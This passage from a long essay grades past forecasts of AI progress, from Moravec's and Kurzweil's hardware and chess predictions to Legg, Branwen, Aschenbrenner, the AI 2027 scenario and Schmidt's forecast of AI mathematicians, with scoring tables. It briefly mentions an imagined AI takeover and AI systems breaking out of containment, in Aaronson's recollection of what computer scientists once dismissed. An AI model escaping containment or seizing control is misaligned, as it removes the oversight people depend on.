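This comparison is rough because the card needs a computer around it, few programs reach the rated speed, and an instruction in Moravec's sense is not quite the same as an arithmetic operation. Inflation has the opposite effect, since $1,599 in 2022 was worth only about $900 in 1998. Even so, Moravec's hardware forecasts were about right and came true early, whereas Kurzweil's were too optimistic by a factor of between eight and 190. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, shows a larger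 gap by comparing his 1999 forecast, 20,000 trillion calculations per second for about $6,000, with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion. That computer offers little arithmetic for its price, but it almost exactly matches what Moravec forecast in 1988 for 2020.

Kurzweil missed because he expected the trend to accelerate. Kurzweil, in *Chronology*, the dated list at the end of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), wrote that computing power per unit of cost had doubled every 18 to 24 months for 40 years. By 2005 Kurzweil believed that the doubling time was down to a year and still shrinking, and fitted this formula to the data:

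S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives 49 billion for 2005 and about 11,000 trillion for 2023. Doubling the 2005 figure every 18 to 24 months, the rate in the 1990 book, gives 25 to 200 trillion for 2023. The graphics card's 32-bit figure is inside that range, so the plain exponential was accurate, and the acceleration that Kurzweil added to it made the forecast too high.

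Moravec had noticed the same acceleration, but his forecast of "before 2030" didn't depend on it. In 1998 a typical AI program had about 500 MIPS to work with. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen in 2015, and at one every 18 months, in 2024, so the forecast left room for a slowdown.

It also contradicted what many people in the chip industry were saying. Moravec wrote that experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that chips were nearing their limits, and that the warnings returned in 1996. Each time, he argued, laboratories already had solutions the engineers had barely noticed. He expected components based on quantum interference to take over eventually, and Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes. Neither has replaced the silicon transistor.

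### The chess forecast

The 1990 *Chronology* predicts that a computer will be world chess champion in 2000. Other sources give an earlier date. For example, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, an admiring review from March 1999, credits the same book with predicting a computer's victory by 1998.

Chess suits a trend-based forecast because players have numerical ratings and machines' ratings had been rising for decades. Moravec's chart of computer ratings starts at 800 in 1956. Kurzweil put the leading machine's rating at 2400 in 1990 and the human champion's at 2800. Machines had therefore gained about 47 points a year, and at that pace they would gain the remaining 400 points in eight and a half years, in 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

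Kasparov was the best-known doubter. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would defeat any grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament, according to its builders. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) expected Deep Thought's successor to beat Kasparov, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov conceded that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" The computer magazine *Compute!* (1990) quoted a representative of the Association for Computing Machinery who expected a computer champion within four years. People who worked on chess machines expected the result sooner than Kurzweil did, so he was not overturning an expert consensus on chess.

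Deep Thought's builders also extrapolated, but from computing speed. Looking one half-move further ahead added about 200 rating points and required examining about six times as many positions. A machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought could look nearly four half-moves further, so they expected it to gain about 800 points and reach 3400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's best rating.

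The machine took longer to build than they had hoped, and in 1997 it examined 200 million positions a second instead of a billion. By the same rule, it should still have been about 300 points stronger than Kasparov, enough to score roughly 85% of the points in a match. It scored 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but the result suggests that extra speed added less strength at the top level than at lower levels. Extending the trend in past ratings was a cruder method, but it predicted the date more accurately.

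### The forecast for 2029

The last entry in the *Chronology* predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In this test, judges exchange written messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. According to the publisher's text for Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, his narrower forecast of human-level intelligence by 2029 dates from his books of 1999 and 2005. He has kept that date for 27 years and has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

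Kurzweil has said in interviews that Stanford University was alarmed by his 2029 date and convened several hundred AI experts. He recalls that most of them agreed machines would reach human level but thought it would take about a century. This is a recollection rather than a survey with published answers, so it is weak evidence of what experts believed. He may be referring to a public symposium at Stanford in April 2000, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised and at which both Kurzweil and Moravec spoke.

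With three years left, the answer depends on the version of the forecast. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Under the stricter terms of the bet with Kapor, each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes a much broader claim, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

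Kurzweil treated passing the Turing test and reaching human-level intelligence as the same event, since the *Chronology* says that the first indicates the second. They have turned out to be separate. AI systems can pass for human in a short chat and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet METR found their time horizons far shorter on computer work that depends on vision. The broad forecast of human-level intelligence is still open, but it is no longer an outlier, since Kokotajlo thinks AI will more likely than not surpass every human expert before 2029.

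Kurzweil also famously predicted a "singularity" in 2045, after which progress would be too fast for people to follow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation, in which, by the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second and the world produces a billion times the computing power of all human brains each year. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never explains why the singularity should come at a billion times and not at some smaller multiple. The hardware premise also looks out of reach, because calculations per dollar would have to double about every seven months from the level of the 2022 graphics card until 2045.

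### Mockery and argument

Some critics mostly made fun of Moravec and Kurzweil. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, Hofstadter called their books "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas" and compared them to good food blended with dog excrement. He added that the rubbish was harder to separate out because the two were smart people, but the remark doesn't identify a false premise. (By 2023, Hofstadter was saying publicly that the progress of language models was frightening.) The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's 1999 book in *The New York Review of Books*, noted that Kurzweil gave "extended, one might even say loving, accounts" of virtual sex. Searle also raised a real problem with copying minds into computers: if there are a thousand copies of a person, which one owns the house? The answer wouldn't change any of Kurzweil's dates, because the problem concerns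 personal identity.

In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that his other predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove wrong. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 prediction that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of information. Rennie replied that France had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and that by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil was right about the network, but a forecaster could have predicted much of this by extrapolating from what France already had.

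The strongest arguments were about software. Moravec acknowledged that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the prospect of intelligent machines within decades. They thought centuries more likely, since 50 years of work had barely produced the abilities of an insect. He replied that the researchers had lacked computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had little money and worked with about 1 MIPS throughout. In the 1980s robots could not reliably cross a room, but once researchers' computers began to improve, robots were driving across the country.

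Hanson thought this conclusion was hasty. He argued that many researchers had avoided the fields in which Moravec saw progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields seemed to need a lot of computing. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines would not necessarily help. In the same commentary, the computer scientist Wlodzislaw Duch wrote that speed is only one necessary condition, and that finding the right structure for a program was already much harder in go than in chess. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that computing power determined the pace of progress.

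Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough. According to AI Impacts, he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that each advance in understanding the brain reveals more complexity, so progress slows as understanding grows. They wrote that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near".

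Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, but that mattered less than either side expected, because today's language models came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without anyone first decoding the brain. This also weakens Hanson's objection, since a program with enough computing power can learn much of the missing knowledge from text. Moravec came closest to describing the method when he wrote in 1998 that big computers at the factory would process large sets of training data, and that the manufacturer would then copy the results into many robots.

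But Moravec was wrong to assume that AI would have to wait until a $1,000 home computer was powerful enough to run it. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. A reader named David Villa objected that such a project might be worth the money, if only because a slightly larger one could produce something better than a human. Moravec answered that hardly anyone saw enough promise in AI to fund it. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on training a single model, which millions of people then use.

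### How the 1999 book scored

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years in enough detail to grade. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a few years. In a longer report later that year, he counted 147 predictions and rated 127 correct.

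In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, split the same chapter into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated from "true" to "false" on a five-point scale. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, using 34 volunteers, one of whom was Kokotajlo.

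| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil's predictions about chips and phone translation show where such gaps come from. He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and later maintained that many if not most chips were of this kind. IEEE Spectrum disputed this on the facts, citing a market survey that expected such chips to make up about a quarter of the memory market, and only about 6% of the rest, by 2015. Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use software to translate phone calls. He counted this as correct because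 smartphone apps for it had appeared at the end of 2009, though he allowed that one could quibble about "common".

The third was that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Because the halves were counted separately, a failed prediction scored 50%.

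The volunteers' grades also have weaknesses, because the volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading and some may not have known which products were on sale. Nobody graded another forecaster's predictions for comparison. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance, since most of the statements were specific, but nobody has calculated what chance would be. Some statements were easy to get right, such as the one the 2020 volunteers rated most accurate, that a human underclass would still be an issue. Those volunteers all agreed that five other statements were false, most of them about virtual reality and simulated touch.

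A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had done better on software. Several software predictions for 2019, such as live captions and translation apps that work in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them by extrapolating from the speech and translation technology of 1999.

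### Event, timing and reason

| Forecast | Event | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: human equivalence, perhaps in the 1980s | Did not happen | Wrong | Assumed a faster build-up of computing than AI researchers could afford |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998: affordable hardware to match a brain by 2020–2030 | Happened, on Moravec's brain estimate | Right, slightly early | Mostly right: prices kept falling |
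| Kurzweil, 1990: computer chess champion by 2000 | Happened in 1997 | Right | Right: mainly faster search |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005: brain-equivalent hardware by about 2019–2023 | Not at that price | Too early | Wrong about acceleration |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level AI by 2029 | Open | Open | Right about the importance of computing, wrong about brain scanning |

A prediction can also come true for a reason unrelated to the forecast. In his chapter on 2019, Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Neither was true at the end of 2019. Within months, both became true in many places because a pandemic led people to use technology that had been available for years.

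Kurzweil's 2029 forecast could turn out similarly. If human-level AI arrives that year, he will have named the date three decades ahead, when many researchers expected to wait a century or more. But $1,000 will probably still buy much less computing than his argument required, and the software will not have come from a map of the brain. Companies will have made up for the shortfall in computing by spending far more on each system than either forecaster expected.

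## What did later forecasters of general AI predict, and how did it turn out?

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the price of hardware because there was little else about AI to measure. By 2020, later forecasters could also chart how much computation went into each new model and how well the model predicted text, and from 2025 they could chart time horizons. Gwern Branwen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo all started from such measurements, though each added a good deal of judgement. Shane Legg started from the growth of computing power and arrived at a personal probability. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, mostly passed on what insiders at AI companies believed, but his forecast about mathematics was one of the best.

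### Shane Legg's dates

On 31 December 2011 Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, wrote in a blog post that his prediction for human-level AGI was once again unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that nothing like a nuclear war happened. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said he got the idea from Kurzweil's 1999 book, which had persuaded him that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially.

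The mode is the single most likely year, and the mean is the average over all the possible years. They differ because a log-normal distribution is lopsided. A commuter whose train usually takes half an hour can arrive at most a few minutes early, but a breakdown can make her two hours late, so her average journey is longer than her most common one. For a waiting time whose logarithm has average μ and standard deviation σ,

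mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's mode is 13 years from the start of 2012, and his mean is 16. That gives σ ≈ 0.37 and a median of about 15 years, or the end of 2026. The same curve gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2021 and a 90% chance by 2036. But in a written interview that year, Legg put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 2018, 2028 and 2050. That spread is far wider, so he was probably less certain than the curve in the blog post suggests.

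In the blog post, Legg also predicted "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, essentially all learned rather than programmed, and it would solve simple problems, including new ones. By that date, separate neural networks had learned each of these skills, but no single system combined them. For example, GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and an OpenAI robot hand could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The closest match came in May 2022, when DeepMind published Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato couldn't hear, and it was weak at tasks unlike those in its training data. The prediction was therefore wrong about the date but largely came true almost two and a half years later. Perhaps a determined team could have built such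 a system in 2019, but Legg had predicted that one would exist, and few people were better placed to build it.

Most computer scientists of that period didn't take the subject seriously enough to argue about dates like Legg's. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago most of them saw an AI takeover within their lifetimes as the fantasy of people "who knew too much science fiction and too little science". They would say the time to panic was when AI systems began to break out of containment and solve Millennium Prize Problems. Legg said in 2011 that serious study of the risks of AGI would remain fringe until people expected AGI in their own lifetimes.

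Legg's forecast has changed little since 2011. In 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. This consistency is somewhat misleading, because the 2011 curve gives AGI only about a 14% chance of arriving in 2027, given that it has not arrived by the end of 2026. Most of the 65% must therefore come from what Legg has seen since 2011, so he would deserve only part of the credit for consistency if AGI did arrive in 2027.

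### Gwern Branwen and the scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, do simple sums and pick up a new task from a few examples. In an essay that month, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that larger networks of the same simple design, trained on more data, would keep gaining abilities that nobody had programmed. In Branwen's account, a small network lowers its error by learning which letters and words go together. After that, most of the remaining errors concern facts, logic and people's motives, so further improvement requires getting better at those.

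Branwen's essay relied on the scaling law, in which error falls smoothly as training compute rises, and added a claim about what the falling error would mean. The essay gave no date for human-level AI, so nobody can grade its timing. In 2023 researchers at Epoch AI built a model that did give dates. They assumed that an AI that can predict a book or a scientific paper almost without error can do its author's job, and used scaling laws to estimate how much compute that would take. The model put the chance of AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2033. The researchers themselves tended to expect slower progress.

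Some critics thought that predicting text could never produce logic. One of them asked GPT-3 whether, if the moon is made of green cheese and cows chew cud, the moon is made of green cheese. GPT-3 answered no, but the correct answer is yes whatever the moon is made of, because the conclusion repeats part of the premise. People see the repetition at once, but the critic argued that a network without explicit symbols cannot represent it. The best-known advocate of adding such symbols is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

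Marcus also argued that scaling was running out, telling Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In February 2025, he wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed, and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. In a survey published the following month, about three quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. Marcus and the physicist Brian Greene later discussed, in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, how the field was quietly giving up on "just scale it" and compensating with other techniques.

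That last point is partly right. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, though they were very unsure because companies keep such figures secret. Models still improved quickly during that year. Todd credits three drivers besides the initial training on text: reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes; longer thinking before each answer; and software that lets a model act as an agent. If Branwen's hypothesis means that bigger networks trained to predict text are enough, it remains unproven, and companies have stopped relying on it. But the newer methods also turn more computation into more ability, and "diminishing returns" was a poor prediction for the next 18 months. The objection about logic has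 held up worst, since AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check line by line.

### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on the internet forum LessWrong. The post is an imagined history of the years ahead, each continuing from the one before, starting with GPT-3 and the growth of training runs. Because it tells one story instead of giving probabilities, readers can grade it only by checking the details.

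| Kokotajlo's forecast in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022: chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. |
| Training runs costing over $100 million by 2023 | Right. OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 cost more than that. |
| Models that reason in steps and use more computation to answer | Right. Researchers described the first in January 2022, and OpenAI's o1 applied both in 2024. |
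| Sweeping controls on exports of AI chips | Right. The US introduced them in October 2022. |
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right for models with public estimates. |
| 2024: excitement fades as chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Wrong. Use and investment both kept growing fast. |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened early. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. |
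| 2026: AI assistants come of age | Broadly right, though more for programming than for everyday errands. |

Kokotajlo's forecasts were most accurate on engineering and money, where he had trends to extend, and less accurate on how people would react. AI reached the milestone he forecast for the game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected, which counts against describing him as someone who always expects things too soon.

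*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, calls his 2021 scenario "surprisingly successful" and names four successes: step-by-step reasoning, the use of more computation at answer time, export controls and $100 million training runs. It adds that the scenario got many things wrong, but doesn't say which. The list somewhat overstates his success, because step-by-step reasoning is one way of using more computation at answer time. It is also hard to say how many successes an informed person should have had, since there is no rival scenario from 2021 in similar detail. Even so, few people in 2021 were writing about chip controls or step-by-step reasoning, and a forecaster could not easily have predicted both by luck alone.

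### Aschenbrenner and the orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. He wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph", not in science fiction.

The graph counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner multiplied the physical computation used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms, since an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result is as good as ten times the chips. On a logarithmic scale the two simply add up:

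log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(physical compute) + log₁₀(algorithmic efficiency)

Each term had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of three. Together they would add four orders of magnitude in the four years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2027. Aschenbrenner gave a range of three to six, with a best guess of about five because spending on chips was speeding up. Effective compute had grown by about as much in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In that time, he wrote, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected another jump as large to take them to the level of an expert. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps, such as having to answer without thinking first or being unable to use a computer.

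The forecast extrapolates trends only as far as effective compute. "Preschooler" and "high-school student" are impressions of how capable the models seemed, and no measurement shows that the next five orders of magnitude will add as much ability as the last five. Every milestone forecast needs an assumption linking its trend to the milestone, and this one rests mostly on that assumption, which is a judgement.

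In July 2025, an interviewer asked Schmidt about Aschenbrenner's view that AI would begin to improve itself explosively in 2026 or 2027. Schmidt thought the dates were too early but pretty close, "probably off by one and a half or two times" (transcript in Singju Post, *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like*, 2025). The end of 2027 was then about two and a half years away, so his correction would move that date to between spring 2029 and mid-2030.

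Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year left to run. If Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that the largest training run barely grew between early 2025 and early 2026, training compute fell behind the trend, on which it should have roughly tripled. Unhobbling, for which Aschenbrenner gave no firm number, made up for much of that shortfall. AI systems can now do parts of a researcher's job extremely well. But by Naam's account, OpenAI and Google published estimates this autumn that the typical task AI completes in their own research is around ten minutes long, which is far short of doing the whole job.

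### How *AI 2027* is doing

In the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates all its coding early in 2027 and has a superintelligent AI by the end of the year. Before publishing it, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Their mode was 2027, but their medians were somewhat later, for the same reason that Legg's mean was later than his mode. Many readers missed this, so the team added a note explaining it to the website in November 2025.

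The reception was mixed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions. But a week before it appeared, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) had described a wide gap between the heads of AI companies, who said machines would soon surpass people, and the many researchers who did not believe them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario's leading company grows in value from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the same growth took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the scenario's pace. Combining many such figures by category gave 58% to 66%, and from this they estimated an overall pace of about 65%, since raised to about 75%.

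Programming benchmark scores were among the measures that progressed most slowly relative to the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected increase. Revenue grew faster than predicted. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, against $18 billion in the scenario, and the gap then widened. For September 2026, the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year. Todd puts the actual figure at around $65 billion, though the company was Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

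The time-horizon forecast got two very different scores because of a mistake in a graph. The team published a model of how METR's 80% time horizon would grow, but the curve they drew to illustrate it was steeper than the model's central path. The actual time horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace of the central path and 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The first figure is the right one for judging the model, while the second is fairer to readers who took the graph for the forecast in April 2025.

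Other choices also affect the total. Counting every prediction equally, instead of every category, gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose this and explain why they prefer the lower number. Some of their qualitative grades are more lenient. They had predicted that programming agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack and make large changes to code by themselves. They saw no especially heavy use of Slack for this, but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct. Another grade, for the speed-up of AI research, depends on a quantity that only they estimate. They marked it as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was at the start.

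Self-graded records call for some suspicion, since Kurzweil gave himself 86% for predictions that outside volunteers marked at 42% or less. The AI 2027 team also graded itself, but it reported that its forecasts had been too fast and published its spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the sums. The greater limitation is that the grades cover only nine months of a 33-month scenario, and people who expected fast progress of any kind would have done well on those months. The scenario is controversial because of its takeoff in 2027, when AI speeds up the work of making better AI. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of that year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the takeoff somewhat later than this calculation implies, because they think the growth of compute and research staff will slow. The team has revised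 its dates several times.

### Schmidt's AI mathematicians

Schmidt's earlier mistake about AI was to underestimate it. He had doubted the technology while running Google, and in 2017 he told a security conference that he had been "proven completely wrong", as Hackett reported in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (2017). By April 2025, in a talk quoted in *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025), he was predicting that within a year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and there would be AI mathematicians "at tippy top of graduate math programs". He also put AGI three to five years away, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*.

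Three months later, in the interview of 17 July 2025, Schmidt made a bolder forecast. He thought AI would likely produce "world class mathematicians" within a year, and programmers of the same standard within one or two years. He argued that mathematics and programming use a smaller vocabulary than everyday language, and that a machine can practise them without sensors or data from the outside world, so more electricity is enough to improve it.

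Schmidt gave a reason for his prediction, but he did not measure anything or extrapolate a trend. He presented his views as part of a "San Francisco consensus" among people who work on AI there. He told a summit in Paris that month that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true", according to Sadki in *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*.

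Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who reports this, quotes only those two words, so it is unclear whether Marcus objected to the deadline, the idea of an AI mathematician or both. Such skepticism was fairly common. In August 2025 a mathematics professor explained in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* why that summer's contest results had not won over the profession. GPT-5's launch the same month was disappointing. Fortune (2025), in an article on fears of an AI bubble, also cited a 19 August newspaper essay co-written by Schmidt, in which he now called it uncertain how soon AGI would arrive.

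A few researchers agreed with him. At a meeting in Heidelberg in September 2025, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora made the case for superhuman AI mathematicians, as Harris reported in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (2025). But in March 2026, Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) still described a "far-off future" in which AI could supply every proof mathematicians wanted.

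### The mathematics of 2026

Schmidt's year ended on 17 July 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years mathematicians had believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, but the model found better ones. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), called the result "clearly impressive". The Algorithmic Bridge describes another success on 10 July.

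On 19 July, two days after the deadline, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that an AI model had resolved another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can run a system of polynomial equations backwards. Roytburg reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) that others had verified the result by the following morning.

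Opinion was still divided at the end of August. Schneier and Rafi, in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), granted that AI was producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers, but thought it "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down. On 6 October it released hundreds more results. Williams, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), counts 706 significant results, while Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), refers to 372 papers. Most of these results came from a single prompt, according to reporting summarised by Torres in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

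On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude over months of work. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and the positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has no human-readable version, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

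Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 had expected such a result in the 2050s. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Even after the Navier–Stokes result, Williams reports, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

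By a strict standard, Schmidt's one-year forecast could still be judged wrong on 17 July 2026, because one or two fine results do not make a world-class mathematician. By October, the output made it hard to dispute. He missed by perhaps three months, when most experts were off by decades. Whether "mathematician" is the right word is still debatable, because Alpöge guided Claude through the Riemann proof, and choosing which problems are worth solving is a large part of what good mathematicians do.

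Schmidt's forecast about programmers did much worse. By April 2026, companies were using AI to write a growing share of their code, but they had not replaced the vast majority of their programmers. Even Kokotajlo, who is not a sceptic, then expected the comparable milestone in mid-2028. Schmidt had given the same reason for both forecasts, so that reason can't fully explain why one came true. Part of the difference may be that a proof is finished once it is correct, whereas a programmer also has to find out what other people want.

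Responding to the October results in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The complaint is fair, since solving 400 problems out of 500 is very different from solving 400 out of 100,000. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. The second possibility is close to the reason Schmidt gave for his optimism in July 2025. On that reading, Marcus was wrong to call the forecast a fantasy, but may yet be right that success in mathematics is weak evidence of progress in other fields.

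Schmidt also predicted that summer that superintelligence would arrive within a decade, defining it as a system that can prove something we know to be true by a proof that no human can understand. The Riemann proof, which came 16 months later, fits the first half of this definition. Nobody understands it yet, but mathematicians have had it for only two weeks, and Aaronson expects them to spend years extracting its ideas.

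## Why were these forecasts dismissed?

Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians in two words, but many other critics of AI forecasts gave reasons. They pointed out that AI researchers had been badly wrong before, that a curve is not an explanation, and that what the forecasters meant was often unclear. People who took the forecasts seriously have suggested other reasons, including that most people misjudge exponential growth and that researchers were afraid of looking foolish. Much of the evidence for these claims about the critics' psychology is indirect.

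### A record of failed optimism

By 1988, when Moravec published *Mind Children*, AI's founders had been missing their deadlines for two decades. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. In 1962 Irving John Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to learn from past AI forecasts.

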